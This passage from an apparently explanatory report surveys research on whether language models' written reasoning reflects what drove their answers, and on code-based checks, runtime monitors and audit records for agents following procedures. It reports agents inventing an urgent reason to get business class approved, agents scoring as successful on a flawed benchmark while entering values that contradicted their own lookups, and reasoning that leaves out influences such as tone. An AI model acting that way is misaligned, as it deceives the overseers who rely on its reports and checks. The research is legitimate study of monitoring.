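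Most models were also more likely to follow an edit that introduced an error than one that corrected an error. This is a problem for reviewers, who normally edit to correct mistakes. However, the researchers could correct only structures that the model had got wrong and corrupt only those it had got right. The corrected cases were probably harder, which may explain some of the difference.

A model may have good reason to ignore an edit. It still had access to the original input, and the standard prompt didn't mention that anyone might have changed the structure. If the rubric marks a point as missing but the student's answer plainly includes it, going back to the student's answer is sensible. A model may also have relied on its own rubric the first time and returned to the input only when the two conflicted. The gap is therefore good evidence that editing a structure does not reliably control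 the answer, but weaker evidence about what caused the original answer.

### Stronger instructions, training and tools

Somov and colleagues then tried three ways to make the models follow the edited structure. The first was to tell the models that someone might have changed the structure and that it took priority. The strongest version of this instruction called the structure "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH". The results were erratic. On AVeriTeC, F_Strong rose from 50% to 76% for Qwen-3 32B but fell from 31% to 21% for Qwen-3 8B.

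They also trained two models on pairs of responses, rewarding the one that followed the edit over the one that kept the old answer. For Qwen-3 8B, this raised F_Strong from 52% to 73% on RiceChem. On AVeriTeC, the same model became more accurate (from 63% to 92%) and more consistent with its own checklists (F_ID rose from 72% to 93%), but no more likely to follow an edited one (F_Strong was 31% before training and 29% after).

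The most effective change was to have the model pass its structure to a tool that computed the answer, which reduced the gap to less than 3 points in most tests. Two small models still had large gaps on RiceChem, apparently because they struggled to write a correct tool call. The size of the improvement on AVeriTeC is uncertain because the paper gives Qwen-3 8B's original gap as 41 points in one place and 63 in another.

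With the tool, average accuracy fell from 49% to 28% on TabFact, from 59% to 50% on AVeriTeC and from 40% to 30% on CRUXEval, and it hardly changed on RiceChem. Without the tool, a model that wrote a faulty query could still give the right verdict by reading the table, but with the tool, the faulty query decided the verdict. Making the model follow the structure removed correct answers that had not depended on it, as happened with DeepSeek's ungrounded answers in the bank checks.

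Somov and colleagues tested only open-weight models and turned off Qwen 3's reasoning mode. The results may not carry over to today's leading closed models, and step 3 would not be possible on most of them.

### When does the model settle on an answer?

If the model would have given the same answer before writing its reasons, the reasons probably did not produce the answer. Datta, Zhao and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) by stopping a model after each sentence of its reasoning and making it answer immediately. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions, solving mathematics problems, writing search queries and choosing a tool.

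Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, changed its answer in only 32% of cases. In the rest, its final answer was the one it gave before any reasoning. After the last change, it wrote another 760 tokens on average. Stopping early could save about 500 tokens per case with a 2% loss in accuracy, so most of the later text was unnecessary.

Answers almost never changed when the task was to choose a tool. This matters for agents that follow procedures because much of their work is choosing the next tool. An agent's log may contain a paragraph of reasons for looking up an order that the agent would have looked up anyway.

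Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, examined the intermediate calculations of nine open-weight models instead of interrupting the models. They used the logit lens, a technique that converts these calculations into a probability for each possible token. They counted a model as committed once the correct answer had a probability above 30%, then checked at each step whether the written reasoning had stated that answer yet. Commitment and written reasoning agreed on 61.9% of steps.

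A mismatch here need not be misleading, since someone who suspects the answer early and then works through the problem properly would also be "committed" long before writing it down. Li and colleagues got a more telling result from steps where the internal signal had already stopped changing, which made up 58% of the mismatches. Replacing the text of such steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 points, while replacing other steps lowered it more.

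On ProsQA, a set of planning problems, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 got 98.3% of the answers right, although its text and internal signal agreed on only 33% of steps. Checking only the answers would not have revealed this disagreement.

### Can a reader tell which steps mattered?

Some steps do change the answer, but a reader may not be able to tell which ones from the text. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a geometry problem. One step was about a possible error in the problem setup and included a decision to check again. A later step was about a possible error in the coordinates of point A. The two steps look equally important, but the first had no effect on the model's chance of reaching its final answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94%.

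To measure this, the researchers had the model continue 50 times from each point in its reasoning. The effect of a step a, given the text s before it, is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where V is the chance of reaching the same final answer from the text so far and Q is the chance once the step has been added. For the step about point A, the effect is 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42. Du and colleagues call a step consequential if it changes the chance by more than 10 points. In their main test, with Qwen3-1.7B, fewer than 2% of steps did.

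Other language models were poor at finding these steps from the text. Even after training for the task, they did well only on solutions that ended in a wrong answer. In those solutions, 55% to 60% of the steps they ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential, close to the maximum of about 61% that measurement noise allowed. In correct solutions, the figure was 8% to 16%, against a maximum of about 72%. Part of the difference may be that the model that wrote the solutions often made up its wrong answer in the last step, which is easy to spot.

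The measure can also undervalue a step, as Du and colleagues acknowledge. If a model is certain to work out that 3 + 4 = 7, the step containing that sum has a measured effect of zero even though the solution needs it. A low score therefore does not prove that a step was unnecessary.

### When the model needs its reasoning

The strongest argument for trusting written reasoning is that some problems are too hard to solve without it. Du and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, one by Scott Emmons and colleagues and one by Sydney Von Arx, which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

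Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, provide direct support. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. The table gives the results for Google's Gemma-2-9B on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Test set | Normal accuracy | Wrong answer after an altered step |
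|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The harder the test set was for the model, the more often the altered step led to a wrong answer. But the type of edit also differed, because the researchers changed numbers or operations on GSM8K and inserted false statements on the other two test sets. When they tested the missing combinations, difficulty clearly mattered more than the type of edit. False statements on GSM8K led to wrong answers only 6.5% of the time, while changed numbers in BIG-Bench Hard's arithmetic problems did so 64.5% of the time.

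Li and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since the text and the internal signal agreed least on the tasks where written reasoning helped most. But that result depends heavily on ProsQA, and it concerns when the model reaches its answer. A model can need its written steps and still reach the answer several steps before stating it.

Jia and Mu see a problem with monitoring a model by reading its reasoning. On easy tasks the text has little influence on the answer, and on hard tasks the model may follow a wrong step before anyone can intervene. The text from hard tasks is more promising for reviewing a finished case, because if a wrong step led to the wrong answer, the record contains that step.

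Node B is probably an easy task in this sense, because a model can read "barely lasts an hour" and answer "faulty" without writing anything first. People break a procedure into nodes to make each question small and clear, but those are the questions for which the model needs its written reasons least. Splitting the procedure therefore makes the controller's record more detailed, but it may also make the reason at each node less informative about the answer.

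The shop could force the model to use its reasons. One call would read the message and write the reasons, and a second call, which never sees the message, would decide from the reasons alone. This meets the definition of faithful reasoning in *CASE* (2026), which requires that the input affect the answer only through the written text. The same paper cautions that forcing the text to determine the answer can produce poor reasoning, such as text that simply gives the answer away. For example, the first call could write "this battery is faulty", and the second would agree. Even if the reasons were good and determined the answer, the shop wouldn't know what caused the model to write them.

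### Using reasons that may not be the real ones

Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning, and they estimate that 21.7% relied on the written reasoning as an account of how a model reached its answer. They suggest still using written reasoning for communication and monitoring, but testing its faithfulness before claiming that it explains a decision.

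A reviewer can check whether a stated reason is true without knowing whether it caused the answer. If the model wrote that an hour of battery life is well below normal for this product, the reviewer can check the manual. If the manual lists a battery life of only one hour, the stated reason doesn't justify the refund, whatever led the model to write "faulty". A reviewer who reads closely can also find contradictions that show something is missing between the steps. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates one side of a triangle as 16 and later uses the correct value, 13, without comment.

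*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between how unfaithful a model's reasoning was and whether its answer was correct. The shop therefore needs to test faithfulness and correctness separately.

To test whether tone affects node B, the shop could rewrite 200 angry complaints in neutral language, keeping the facts the same, and run both versions. Suppose the answer changes in 30 cases, and 26 of those change from "faulty" to "not faulty" when the anger is removed. Random variation between runs would produce about as many changes in each direction, so tone is almost certainly influencing the model. The shop can then read the reasons the model gave for the angry versions of those 26 complaints. If none of them mentions tone, the model left tone out of its reasons even though it helped decide the cases.

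This is much the same test that Turpin and colleagues ran in 2023 and, like theirs, it can detect only the influences that someone thought to test for. If the model also favours customers who write long messages, the shop won't find out until somebody varies the length.

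## What can be guaranteed when code makes the decision?

If the shop cannot be sure that the model's reasons explain its decision, it can let code decide, as in the version of the returns procedure where the model reports only whether the item is faulty. Researchers have tried this approach in mathematics, logic and medicine. It does guarantee something, but less than it may first appear to.

### The model translates and a program computes

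Three methods from 2023 established the idea. In PAL (program-aided language models), Luyu Gao and colleagues had a model write a short Python program instead of a worked solution. For the cafeteria apple problem, the model would write `23 - 20 + 6` and Python would compute 9. In Logic-LM, by Liangming Pan and colleagues, the model translates the premises of a logic problem into formulas, and a solver derives the conclusion. Faithful Chain-of-Thought, by Qing Lyu and colleagues, mixes plain-language steps with code and takes the answer only from running the code.

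In all three, anyone can rerun the program and see how it produced the answer. But the model's translation of the problem into code can still be wrong. If the model mistakenly writes `23 + 20 + 6`, Python will return 49 every time.

*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026) trained four small models (2 to 4 billion parameters) to write a graph instead of prose. Each node is either a number from the problem or an operation on earlier nodes. A program computes the nodes in order, and the last one is the answer. The training rewarded graphs that were well formed, gave the right answer and shared intermediate values with a reference graph.

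One of their tests shows why it matters whether the answer comes from running a graph or directly from the model. They changed the meaning of the arithmetic signs in GSM8K problems and gave the new definitions in the prompt. For example, if a + b now means a + b − 2, then 3 + 6 is 7. Qwen3-4B wrote a graph for each problem and then stated an answer. Running the graphs gave the right answer 44% of the time, but the stated answers were right only 0.2% of the time. In 42% of cases, the stated answer was correct for the original problem, so the model was probably recalling memorised answers.

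The table shows average accuracy across the four models. The first two methods write ordinary prose.

| Test set | Trained on written solutions | Trained by reward, prose | Trained by reward, graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K with changed signs | 24% | 8% | 35% |
| iGSM (computer-generated problems) | 49% | 32% | 59% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 40% | 61% | 19% |

Senatorov and colleagues attribute the poor result on MATH partly to memorisation, since a separate test suggested that the models had already seen many of these problems. The result may also be poor because the model writes only the graph, so it has no space to work out which operations a hard problem needs.

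### Running a medical guideline as code

A medical guideline resembles the returns procedure on a larger scale. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, present a system called MedDEx that splits the work as follows:

1. The model reads the patient's record and fills in a form. Each field has a fixed list of permitted values, and some of the lists include "unknown". For conditions that need a calculation, the model extracts only the evidence, such as the size of a tumour.
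2. Code computes those conditions from the evidence.
3. Code walks through the guideline's graph, testing a condition at each node, until it reaches an endpoint.
4. The model writes the treatment plan using the record, the form and the part of the guideline for that endpoint. If the endpoint allows several options, the model chooses among them.

For lung cancer, the main calculation is the stage. It has three parts: T for the size and local spread of the tumour, N for the lymph nodes, and M for spread to distant organs. Code then picks one of nine treatment scenarios. For cancers that have not spread to distant organs, the rules are about as short as the shop's:

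```
if tumour_removed:            treatment after surgery
elif N == 3:                  advanced, not operable
elif N == 2 or T in (3, 4):   possibly operable
else:                         operable
```

In one case, surgeons had removed a 1.8 cm tumour with a mutation in the EGFR gene, and one lymph node contained cancer. The model recorded these facts, and code computed the stage (T1b, N1, M0) and took the first branch. The model then recommended at least three years of the drug osimertinib, as the patient's doctor had. A competing system missed the affected lymph node.

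GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 drafted the rules as code. Lu and colleagues tested the code, compared it with the guidelines and froze it before the evaluation, but they note that these checks are not an independent clinical validation.

The table compares two models working alone with the same models inside MedDEx.

| Test | Qwen3-8B alone | Qwen3-8B in MedDEx | Llama-3.1-8B alone | Llama-3.1-8B in MedDEx |
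|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEGA-CDP, agreement with the right conclusion | 83.2% | 96.3% | 74.3% | 92.2% |
| MedGUIDE, correct option | 68.8% | 69.7% | 66.7% | 69.3% |

For the MEGA-CDP benchmark, Chen, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 invent a patient for every path through a set of decision trees. MedDEx runs code compiled from those trees, so every patient in the benchmark fits one of its paths, but real patients will not always fit one.

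MedGUIDE consists of multiple-choice questions. When several options remained after the code had finished, the model had to choose among them, which left little room for improvement. MedDEx needed only 2 calls to the model per question, while MedAgents, a system in which several copies of a model discuss the case, needed about 21 for nearly the same accuracy.

### Why the cancer stage was usually wrong

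The third test, LungCURE, uses 1,000 real lung cancer records in Chinese and English, each with the plan the patient's doctor wrote. MedDEx got the exact stage right in only 18% to 32% of cases, depending on the model and language. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on the English records.

| Who works out the stage | T right | N right | M right | All three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 27% | 36% | 44% | 8% |
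| Code, from evidence the model extracted | 52% | 71% | 67% | 27% |

A stage is exactly right only if all three parts are right. If errors in the three parts were independent, the chance of this would be 0.52 × 0.71 × 0.67, or about 25%, close to the observed 27%. T was the hardest part for both. It depends on the tumour's size, which nearby structures it has invaded and whether there are other nodules, so overlooking one sentence can change it.

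The code follows a published staging standard, so most of the errors probably come from the model misreading the record. But Lu and colleagues do not break the errors down further, and some may come from gaps in the records or the code.

A wrong stage does not always lead to a wrong treatment. In the rules above, T1 and T2 tumours share a branch, as do N0 and N1. When Lu and colleagues had the model, rather than code, work out the stage, exact staging accuracy fell by 18.8 points, but agreement with the doctors' plans fell by only 1.3.

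### The same facts with a different decider

To isolate the effect of the rules, Lu and colleagues gave the model and the code the same patient facts and the correct stage, then had each pick one of the nine scenarios. The model rows build on one another, from the first to the fifth.

| Who picks the scenario | Exact match | Match within broader groups |
|---|---|---|
| Model, with a list of the scenarios | 38.3% | 54.4% |
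| Model, with the guideline's entry rules as well | 59.5% | 75.2% |
| Model, with chain of thought | 58.3% | 94.2% |
| Model, with nine worked examples | 35.4% | 93.3% |
| Model, with a vote over five samples | 36.1% | 93.3% |
| Code | 79.9% | 94.2% |

Code beat the best version of the model by 20 points. With chain of thought, the model matched code at finding the right broad group but often chose the wrong scenario within it. Voting hardly helped, which suggests that the model made the same mistakes in most samples.

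The 79.9% does not measure how well the code follows the guideline. A keyword program derived the reference scenarios from the doctors' plans, and doctors sometimes have good reasons to depart from a guideline. The patient facts could also contain errors.

In another test, Lu and colleagues kept the rules unchanged but applied them to worse information about the patient. The full system matched the reference scenario in 67% of cases. When the rules were applied to a free-text patient summary and a stage predicted by the model, the result matched in only 25%.

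Much of the benefit also came from narrowing what the model reads. When the model was given the correct stage but had to pick the scenario itself, agreement with the doctors' plans fell by 4.7 points. Giving it all nine sections of the guideline, instead of only the relevant one, lowered agreement by 15.7 points.

The three models tested on following the rules had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 drafted the rules but were not tested on following them. A model of their size might follow nine written rules with few mistakes, which would shrink the advantage of using code.

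### What exactly does the code guarantee?

Let s stand for the facts extracted from a document and R for the rules. The guarantee is that

if s = s′, then R(s) = R(s′)

Two runs that extract the same facts take the same path, even if they are for different customers. If both customers' batteries count as faulty and the dates and prices match, both customers get the same decision.

The guarantee covers only the steps after the model has extracted the facts, and the model can extract different facts from the same document on another run. In MedDEx, the final plan can also vary because a model writes it.

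A correct decision also requires that the facts are right, that the rules encode the policy, and that the rules cover the case. Each of these can fail in the returns procedure even if the code runs as written. In every row below, the battery is faulty and the item cost 240.

| What goes wrong | What the code receives | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28 days, faulty, 240 | Human review |
| The model misreads the complaint | 28 days, not faulty, 240 | Store credit |
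| A programmer typed 20 instead of 30 | 28 days, faulty, 240 | Refusal |
| The customer collected the item, so there is no delivery date | No date, faulty, 240 | Depends on how the code treats a blank |

In the second row, the code correctly compares 28 with 30, then applies the rule for items that are not faulty. The customer gets the wrong result even though every step in the log follows from the one before.

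A wrong fact does not always change the decision. If the battery had arrived 40 days ago, the code would have refused the return before using the model's answer about the fault. So if the rules are right and cover every case,

P(correct decision) ≥ P(all facts correct)

The shop can therefore check the model's facts against a sample of old cases and use the result as a minimum for the accuracy of its decisions on similar cases.

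Gaps in coverage are easy to miss because the last rule in a list often catches every remaining case. In MedDEx's published list, patients whose cancer has spread go to one set of scenarios if they have a treatable mutation and to another if they do not. Taken literally, the list also sends patients who have not been tested for a mutation to the second set. MedDEx passes the unknown mutation status to the model that writes the plan, but only after the code has chosen the scenario. Allowing "unknown" on the form helps only if the rules cover that answer.

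### A valid format can hold a wrong answer

Software can at least ensure that the facts arrive in the right format. In grammar-constrained output, a program works out before each token which tokens could continue a valid answer. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest:

p′(t) = p(t) / Σ_u p(u)

where the sum runs over the permitted tokens.

Suppose node B accepts only "yes", "no" and "unknown", and treat each as one token. The probabilities are invented.

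| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30% | 37.5% |
| No | 45% | 56.25% |
| Unknown | 5% | 6.25% |
| Well | 20% | 0% |

The controller is guaranteed never to receive "Well, that depends", provided the output does not hit its length limit. But "no" is still one and a half times as likely as "yes", so the model is as likely as before to favour the wrong answer.

Lu and colleagues also ran the scenario test with output constrained so that the model could only name one of the nine scenarios, without reasoning first. It matched the reference in 12% of cases, compared with 11% expected from random guessing. The missing reasoning may explain much of the low accuracy, but every wrong answer had a valid format.

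Senatorov and colleagues found a similar pattern without such a constraint. Their models had mostly learned to write valid graphs, but the graphs were not always correct. On the GSM8K problems with changed signs, 72% to 87% of the failures came from wrong operations or formulas.

### Checking actions during a task

MedDEx makes one decision from a finished record, but an agent collects facts as it acts, so it may have issued a refund, for example, before code can test the final decision. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), who also built the MANTRA benchmark, describe in *MENTOR* a system that checks each action before the agent takes it. Their example is a company's rules for business travel. Employees must check the distance before booking, must not fly if it is under 500 km, and may fly business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is left.

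A language model first translates the manual into temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events. For a trip from x to y, two of the formulas are, in simplified form:

¬book(x, y) W check(x, y)

F booked(x, y)

The first forbids booking until the agent has checked the distance. W means "until", and the ban lasts forever if the check never happens. The second requires a successful booking before the task ends (F means "eventually"). Without it, an agent could comply by checking the distance and then stopping.

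A program turns the formulas into a game between the agent and its environment. The agent chooses a tool call, the environment determines the result, and each position in the game stores what the rules still require. A call is unsafe if it breaks a rule immediately or leads to a position where a violation is unavoidable.

For example, suppose the shop requires a photo of every faulty item before it closes a case, and customers can send photos only during the chat. Ending the chat before the customer sends the photo breaks no rule by itself, but makes the photo impossible to get. If the formulas included these facts, MENTOR would block the agent from ending the chat at that point.

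A separate solver checks the details of each call, such as seat class. When MENTOR blocks a call, it gives the agent the relevant rule and a permitted alternative. An agent that receives only a refusal may get stuck. In one run, a competing system with a language model as judge blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless searches, because it had misinterpreted the manual.

The check also has to use evidence that the agent cannot invent. Without MENTOR, agents that failed to book business class often made up an urgent reason and tried again. MENTOR accepts a reason only if it was in the original request.

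The table shows the share of tasks that each agent completed correctly in all five of five runs (pass^5).

| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini | With MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5 | With MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| Retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

Each domain has only 43 to 57 tasks, so some of the smaller gains could be due to chance. On a separate banking benchmark, the small Llama 3.1 rose from 0% to 76%.

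These rates are well below 100% even though the check is deterministic, partly because a model writes the formulas. When Claude Sonnet instead of Claude Opus 5 translated the Operations manual, the share of tasks that a Qwen3 agent solved in all three runs fell from 64% to 34%.

Another model turns the request and any free-text tool results into facts for the game, and its mistakes can be just as damaging. On Sneaky Sasquatch, the Qwen3 agent solved 80% of tasks in all three runs when GPT-4.1 did this job. With any of five open-weight models not trained for the job, it solved 2% to 7%. On the retail tasks, the choice of model made little difference.

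MENTOR also makes an exception to prevent endless runs. On these tasks, it lets the agent finish after 25 calls even if some duties remain.

While testing MENTOR, Anand and colleagues found a flaw in the patient registration tasks of *SOP-Bench*. The registration tool returns the correct stored result whatever the agent enters, and the scoring program checks only tool results. In 68% of the runs scored as successes for Qwen3 without MENTOR, the agent had entered values that contradicted its own earlier lookups. Claude Opus 4's perfect score on patient registration may therefore overstate how well it followed the procedure.

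### When does a check have to run?

A check can prevent a mistake only if it runs before the mistake happens. Kang and colleagues prove a simple version of this for their system PolicyGuide, which uses a second model to track an agent's place in a workflow. They show that a check that never errs and that the agent cannot ignore keeps every run compliant if and only if it runs before every action that could be the agent's first deviation.

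Many systems run a check only when the agent tries to change an account. In telephone support, an agent can make a mistake much earlier, for instance by telling a customer to restart a phone before diagnosing the fault. Kang and colleagues found that 54% of the requirements in the telephone-support policy concern the order of steps, compared with about 5% in the airline policy and 4% in the retail policy.

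The results follow the same pattern. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 succeeded in all four attempts at a task.

| Domain | No check | Check on account changes | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone support | 19% | 20% | 61% |
| Airline | 46% | 58% | 62% |
| Retail | 60% | 61% | 61% |

PolicyGuide does not meet the conditions of the proof because it usually runs only after the customer has written something, its judgements come from a language model, and the agent can ignore its advice. Kang and colleagues say that PolicyGuide is not a guarantee.

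In a test of 160 telephone-support runs, 56% of runs with PolicyGuide followed every required step and reached the right outcome, compared with 17.5% without it. More than a third of the PolicyGuide runs that reached the right outcome still broke the procedure somewhere.

### Which requirements can a program check?

Before code can enforce a rule, someone has to decide whether code can check it. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) calls a requirement decidable if a fixed procedure can settle it from stated facts without interpretation. "Keep logs for 24 months" is decidable, but "make an adequate disclosure" needs judgement, as does the word "faulty".

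A single rule can contain both a condition that code can check and one that requires judgment. If a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days, code can count the days, but someone has to judge which conflicts are material. A program that tested for materiality by searching for the word "conflict" would approve disclosures that nobody had assessed. Using a model to count the days would also be a mistake, but it would mostly waste money.

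A company with thousands of rules might ask a model to sort them. Rhodes tested this with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus and Llama-3.1-70B on 832 requirements from sources such as the EU AI Act, US financial guidance and the rules of a working credit agent. Rhodes measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was between 0.92 and 0.99 for obvious cases, but between 0.20 and 0.50 for regulatory text.

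No model was reliably cautious. GPT-4o wrongly called only 1% of the judgement requirements decidable on regulatory text, but 71% on the credit agent's rules. The other three models also made this mistake more often on the agent's rules. Rhodes suggests that these rules sound more mechanical than they are because they mention fields such as "customer_consent_logged". Code can read that field, but the agent fills it in, so the check would only confirm what the agent reported.

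More detailed instructions made the models agree more often without making them reliable. On 71 requirements from regulatory text, the models disagreed at first and agreed once they had a decision procedure and worked examples. The answers they agreed on were right 58% of the time, while calling all 71 requirements decidable would have been right 75% of the time.

The method accepted a requirement as decidable only if all four models agreed. On regulatory text, 97% of the accepted requirements really were decidable, but the method found only about a fifth of the decidable ones. On the agent's rules, the models made the same mistakes as one another, and 7 of the 41 accepted requirements needed judgement.

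Rhodes then wrote the check for each rule and tested it. The check had to rely on fields that the agent could not write, respond when those fields changed, and give the same result when the record was reworded. This method accepted 20 of the 73 agent rules, 3 of them wrongly. Its 15% error rate was only slightly lower than the 17% from requiring all four models to agree, and it missed the study's target.

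The models in the study are old, a language model supplied the reference answers for the regulatory text, and only 24 of the agent's rules needed judgement. In a smaller test, a person sorted 53 financial rules, and the models again disagreed. This time, all of them erred mainly by treating decidable rules as matters of judgement. The evidence that models disagree is therefore stronger than the evidence about which way they err.

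With only three rules, the shop does not need a model to sort them, but it should check where each fact comes from. Suppose the shop adds a rule that it will refund an item only if the customer has confirmed that she did not drop it, and the agent ticks a box to record this. The code will refuse every refund without a tick, but a tick does not prove that the agent asked her.

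## Can a structured run support accountability?

Suppose the shop's agent never asks a customer whether she dropped her item, so the box for her answer stays unticked and the code rejects the refund. When she objects, the log shows that the code followed the rule, but not who decided that an unticked box should mean no refund or who can correct the mistake.

### What accountability requires

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) describes how William I made the property holders of England account for their possessions in 1085. Citizens now expect the authorities to account to them instead.

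Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a court, an ombudsman or a journalist. Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but the definition also applies to a shop.

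The forum need not impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman often can't, but may still get a complaint put right. No one has to suffer a penalty either, but according to Bovens, being held to account differs from merely handing over information because a penalty is possible.

| Part of the relationship | In the returns case | What a trace can add |
|---|---|---|
| An actor and a forum | The shop, and whoever hears complaints about it | Their names, if the shop enters them |
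| A duty to account | Consumer law or the shop's own terms | Nothing |
| Explanation | Why this customer got store credit | The facts, the rules and the path |
| Justification | Why the limits are 30 days and 200 | At most, the name of whoever set them |
| Questions | "What if she had sent a photo?" | A rerun with different facts |
| Judgement | Whether the shop treated her properly | Evidence |
| Possible consequences | A reversal, compensation or a fine | Nothing |

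A language model could write a justification and answer follow-up questions, but its answers would be new text, which may not match what caused the decision. The model also has nothing to lose, because if the shop drops it after a scandal, the shop and the company that sells the model bear the losses.

Bovens also distinguishes accountability from control, which is any means of directing what someone does. A controller that blocks refunds over 200 until a person has reviewed them is a form of control, and it works without anyone explaining anything. An enforced structure can therefore prevent a wrong refund without making anyone answerable when a valid request is refused.

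### Many hands

Bovens describes the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to what a large organisation does that outsiders can't tell who did what. In the returns case, a manager chose the 30-day limit, a programmer typed it in, somebody else wrote the criteria for "faulty", an AI company trained the model, and an employee reviewed the file. Each can blame another. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996 that computers make this worse, partly because so many people build them and partly because the computer is a convenient scapegoat.

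According to Bovens, a forum can hold to account the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, every member equally, or each person in proportion to what they did. Holding the organisation to account serves the customer best, because she doesn't have to find out who typed 20 instead of 30. Inside the shop, the last option is the fairest, and a trace helps most with it, because a version history can show who changed the limit, when, and who approved the change.

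People can also blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who is blamed when an automated system they had little control over fails. In the returns procedure, this operator is the reviewer after node C. Even if the shop gives her 30 seconds per case and shows her only the model's summary, her name is still the last one in the log when a decision turns out to be wrong. A fair record would therefore include what she saw, how long she had, and whether she was free to choose another outcome.

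### Proving that everyone got the same rules

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argue in *Accountable Algorithms* that publishing the code, the obvious remedy for a suspicious customer, is often neither necessary nor sufficient. Most people can't read code, and even experts struggle to predict what it will do. If a system learned its rule from data, the code shows only the method of learning. Publishing a rule also doesn't prove that the organisation used it. Some rules have to stay secret, such as those a tax office uses to detect fraud.

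Kroll and colleagues propose a more modest goal, procedural regularity, which in the shop's case would mean the following:

- The shop applied the same rules to every customer.
- It fixed and recorded the rules before it knew whose cases they would decide.
- Each decision can be reproduced from the rules and the inputs.
- Nobody with an interest in the outcome controlled any random choice.

Cryptography can demonstrate much of this without full disclosure. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* describes audit logs that the public can verify, built from commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, because it fixes a text without revealing it. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. If the shop had a secret limit on how many items a customer may return in a year, it could proceed like this:

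1. Publish a commitment to the full set of rules before the cases arrive. If the shop later changes a rule, the rules will no longer match the commitment.
2. For each case, publish a commitment to the inputs and the decision.
3. Publish a proof that the committed rules, applied to the committed inputs, give that decision.
4. Let the customer, or an expert acting for her, check the proof. Neither learns the secret limit or anything about other customers.

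If the programmer typed 20 instead of 30 before step 1, every proof will still pass verification. Kroll and colleagues accept this and say that procedural regularity does not make a policy good.

A language model makes the third property harder to achieve. The shop can treat the model as part of the rules, but then it has to keep the same model and run it on software that gives repeatable output. Or it can treat the model's answer at node B as an input, which is much easier, but then the proof covers only what happened after the model answered.

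The fourth property matters because a dishonest operator can use a random process to hide misconduct. Kroll and colleagues imagine a decision that depends on a coin weighted to land heads 99 times out of 100. If the operator reports tails, nobody can show that the result was improper. The operator can also use a computer to repeat the draw thousands of times in minutes, then keep the result they prefer.

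The same trick would work at node B. Suppose the model calls the battery faulty in 90% of runs, and the shop doesn't want to pay. If the shop runs the model 20 times, it has an 88% chance of getting at least one "not faulty", and the record of that run would look normal. One defence is to number every call to the model in a log that the shop can't edit. Another is to take the random seed from a public source that releases it only after the complaint has arrived, though this works only if the software can reproduce the run.

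*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) criticises the assumption that being able to see a system means being able to understand and govern it, and sets out ten limitations of transparency as an ideal. This challenges the publication of code more than it challenges Kroll and colleagues, who also doubt that better visibility is the answer. But it also points to a limit of their proofs, since the customer could verify every one and still have nobody to complain to.

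Someone must also be willing and able to examine the records. Kemper and Kolkman (2019) make this point in their title, *Transparent to whom? No algorithmic accountability without a critical audience*. Individual customers are a weak audience, as Kroll and colleagues point out, because a person who sees only her own case can't tell whether the shop treats other groups differently. A customer who wrongly gets a refund also has no reason to report it. At least one forum therefore needs access to the records of many cases.

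### What should the record contain?

A record sufficient for the battery case could look like this (the details are invented).

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The customer's full message; delivery date and price, with the database and time they came from; the product listing as it stood on the day of sale |
| Rules | Returns policy, version 7, with its code; written by the head of returns; in force since 1 March |
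| Model | Name, version, settings and the exact prompt for node B |
| Node A | Limit 30 days; value 28; decided by code |
| Node B | Criterion: the product fails to do something described in its listing. Listing: ten hours of battery life. Quoted evidence: "barely lasts an hour". Answer: faulty; decided by the model |
| Node C | Limit 200; value 240; decided by code |
| Attempts | One call to the model, no retries |
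| Human review | Who reviewed the case, what they saw, how long they had, what they decided |
| Overrides | Old outcome, new outcome, who changed it and why |
| Responsible person | The head of returns |
| Appeal | How to appeal, by when, who hears the appeal and what they can change |

The shop needs to keep its own copy of the listing, because the seller might later edit "ten hours" to "up to two hours". It should also add corrections as new entries instead of overwriting old ones. Otherwise a reviewer who overrides the model would erase the evidence that the model was wrong.

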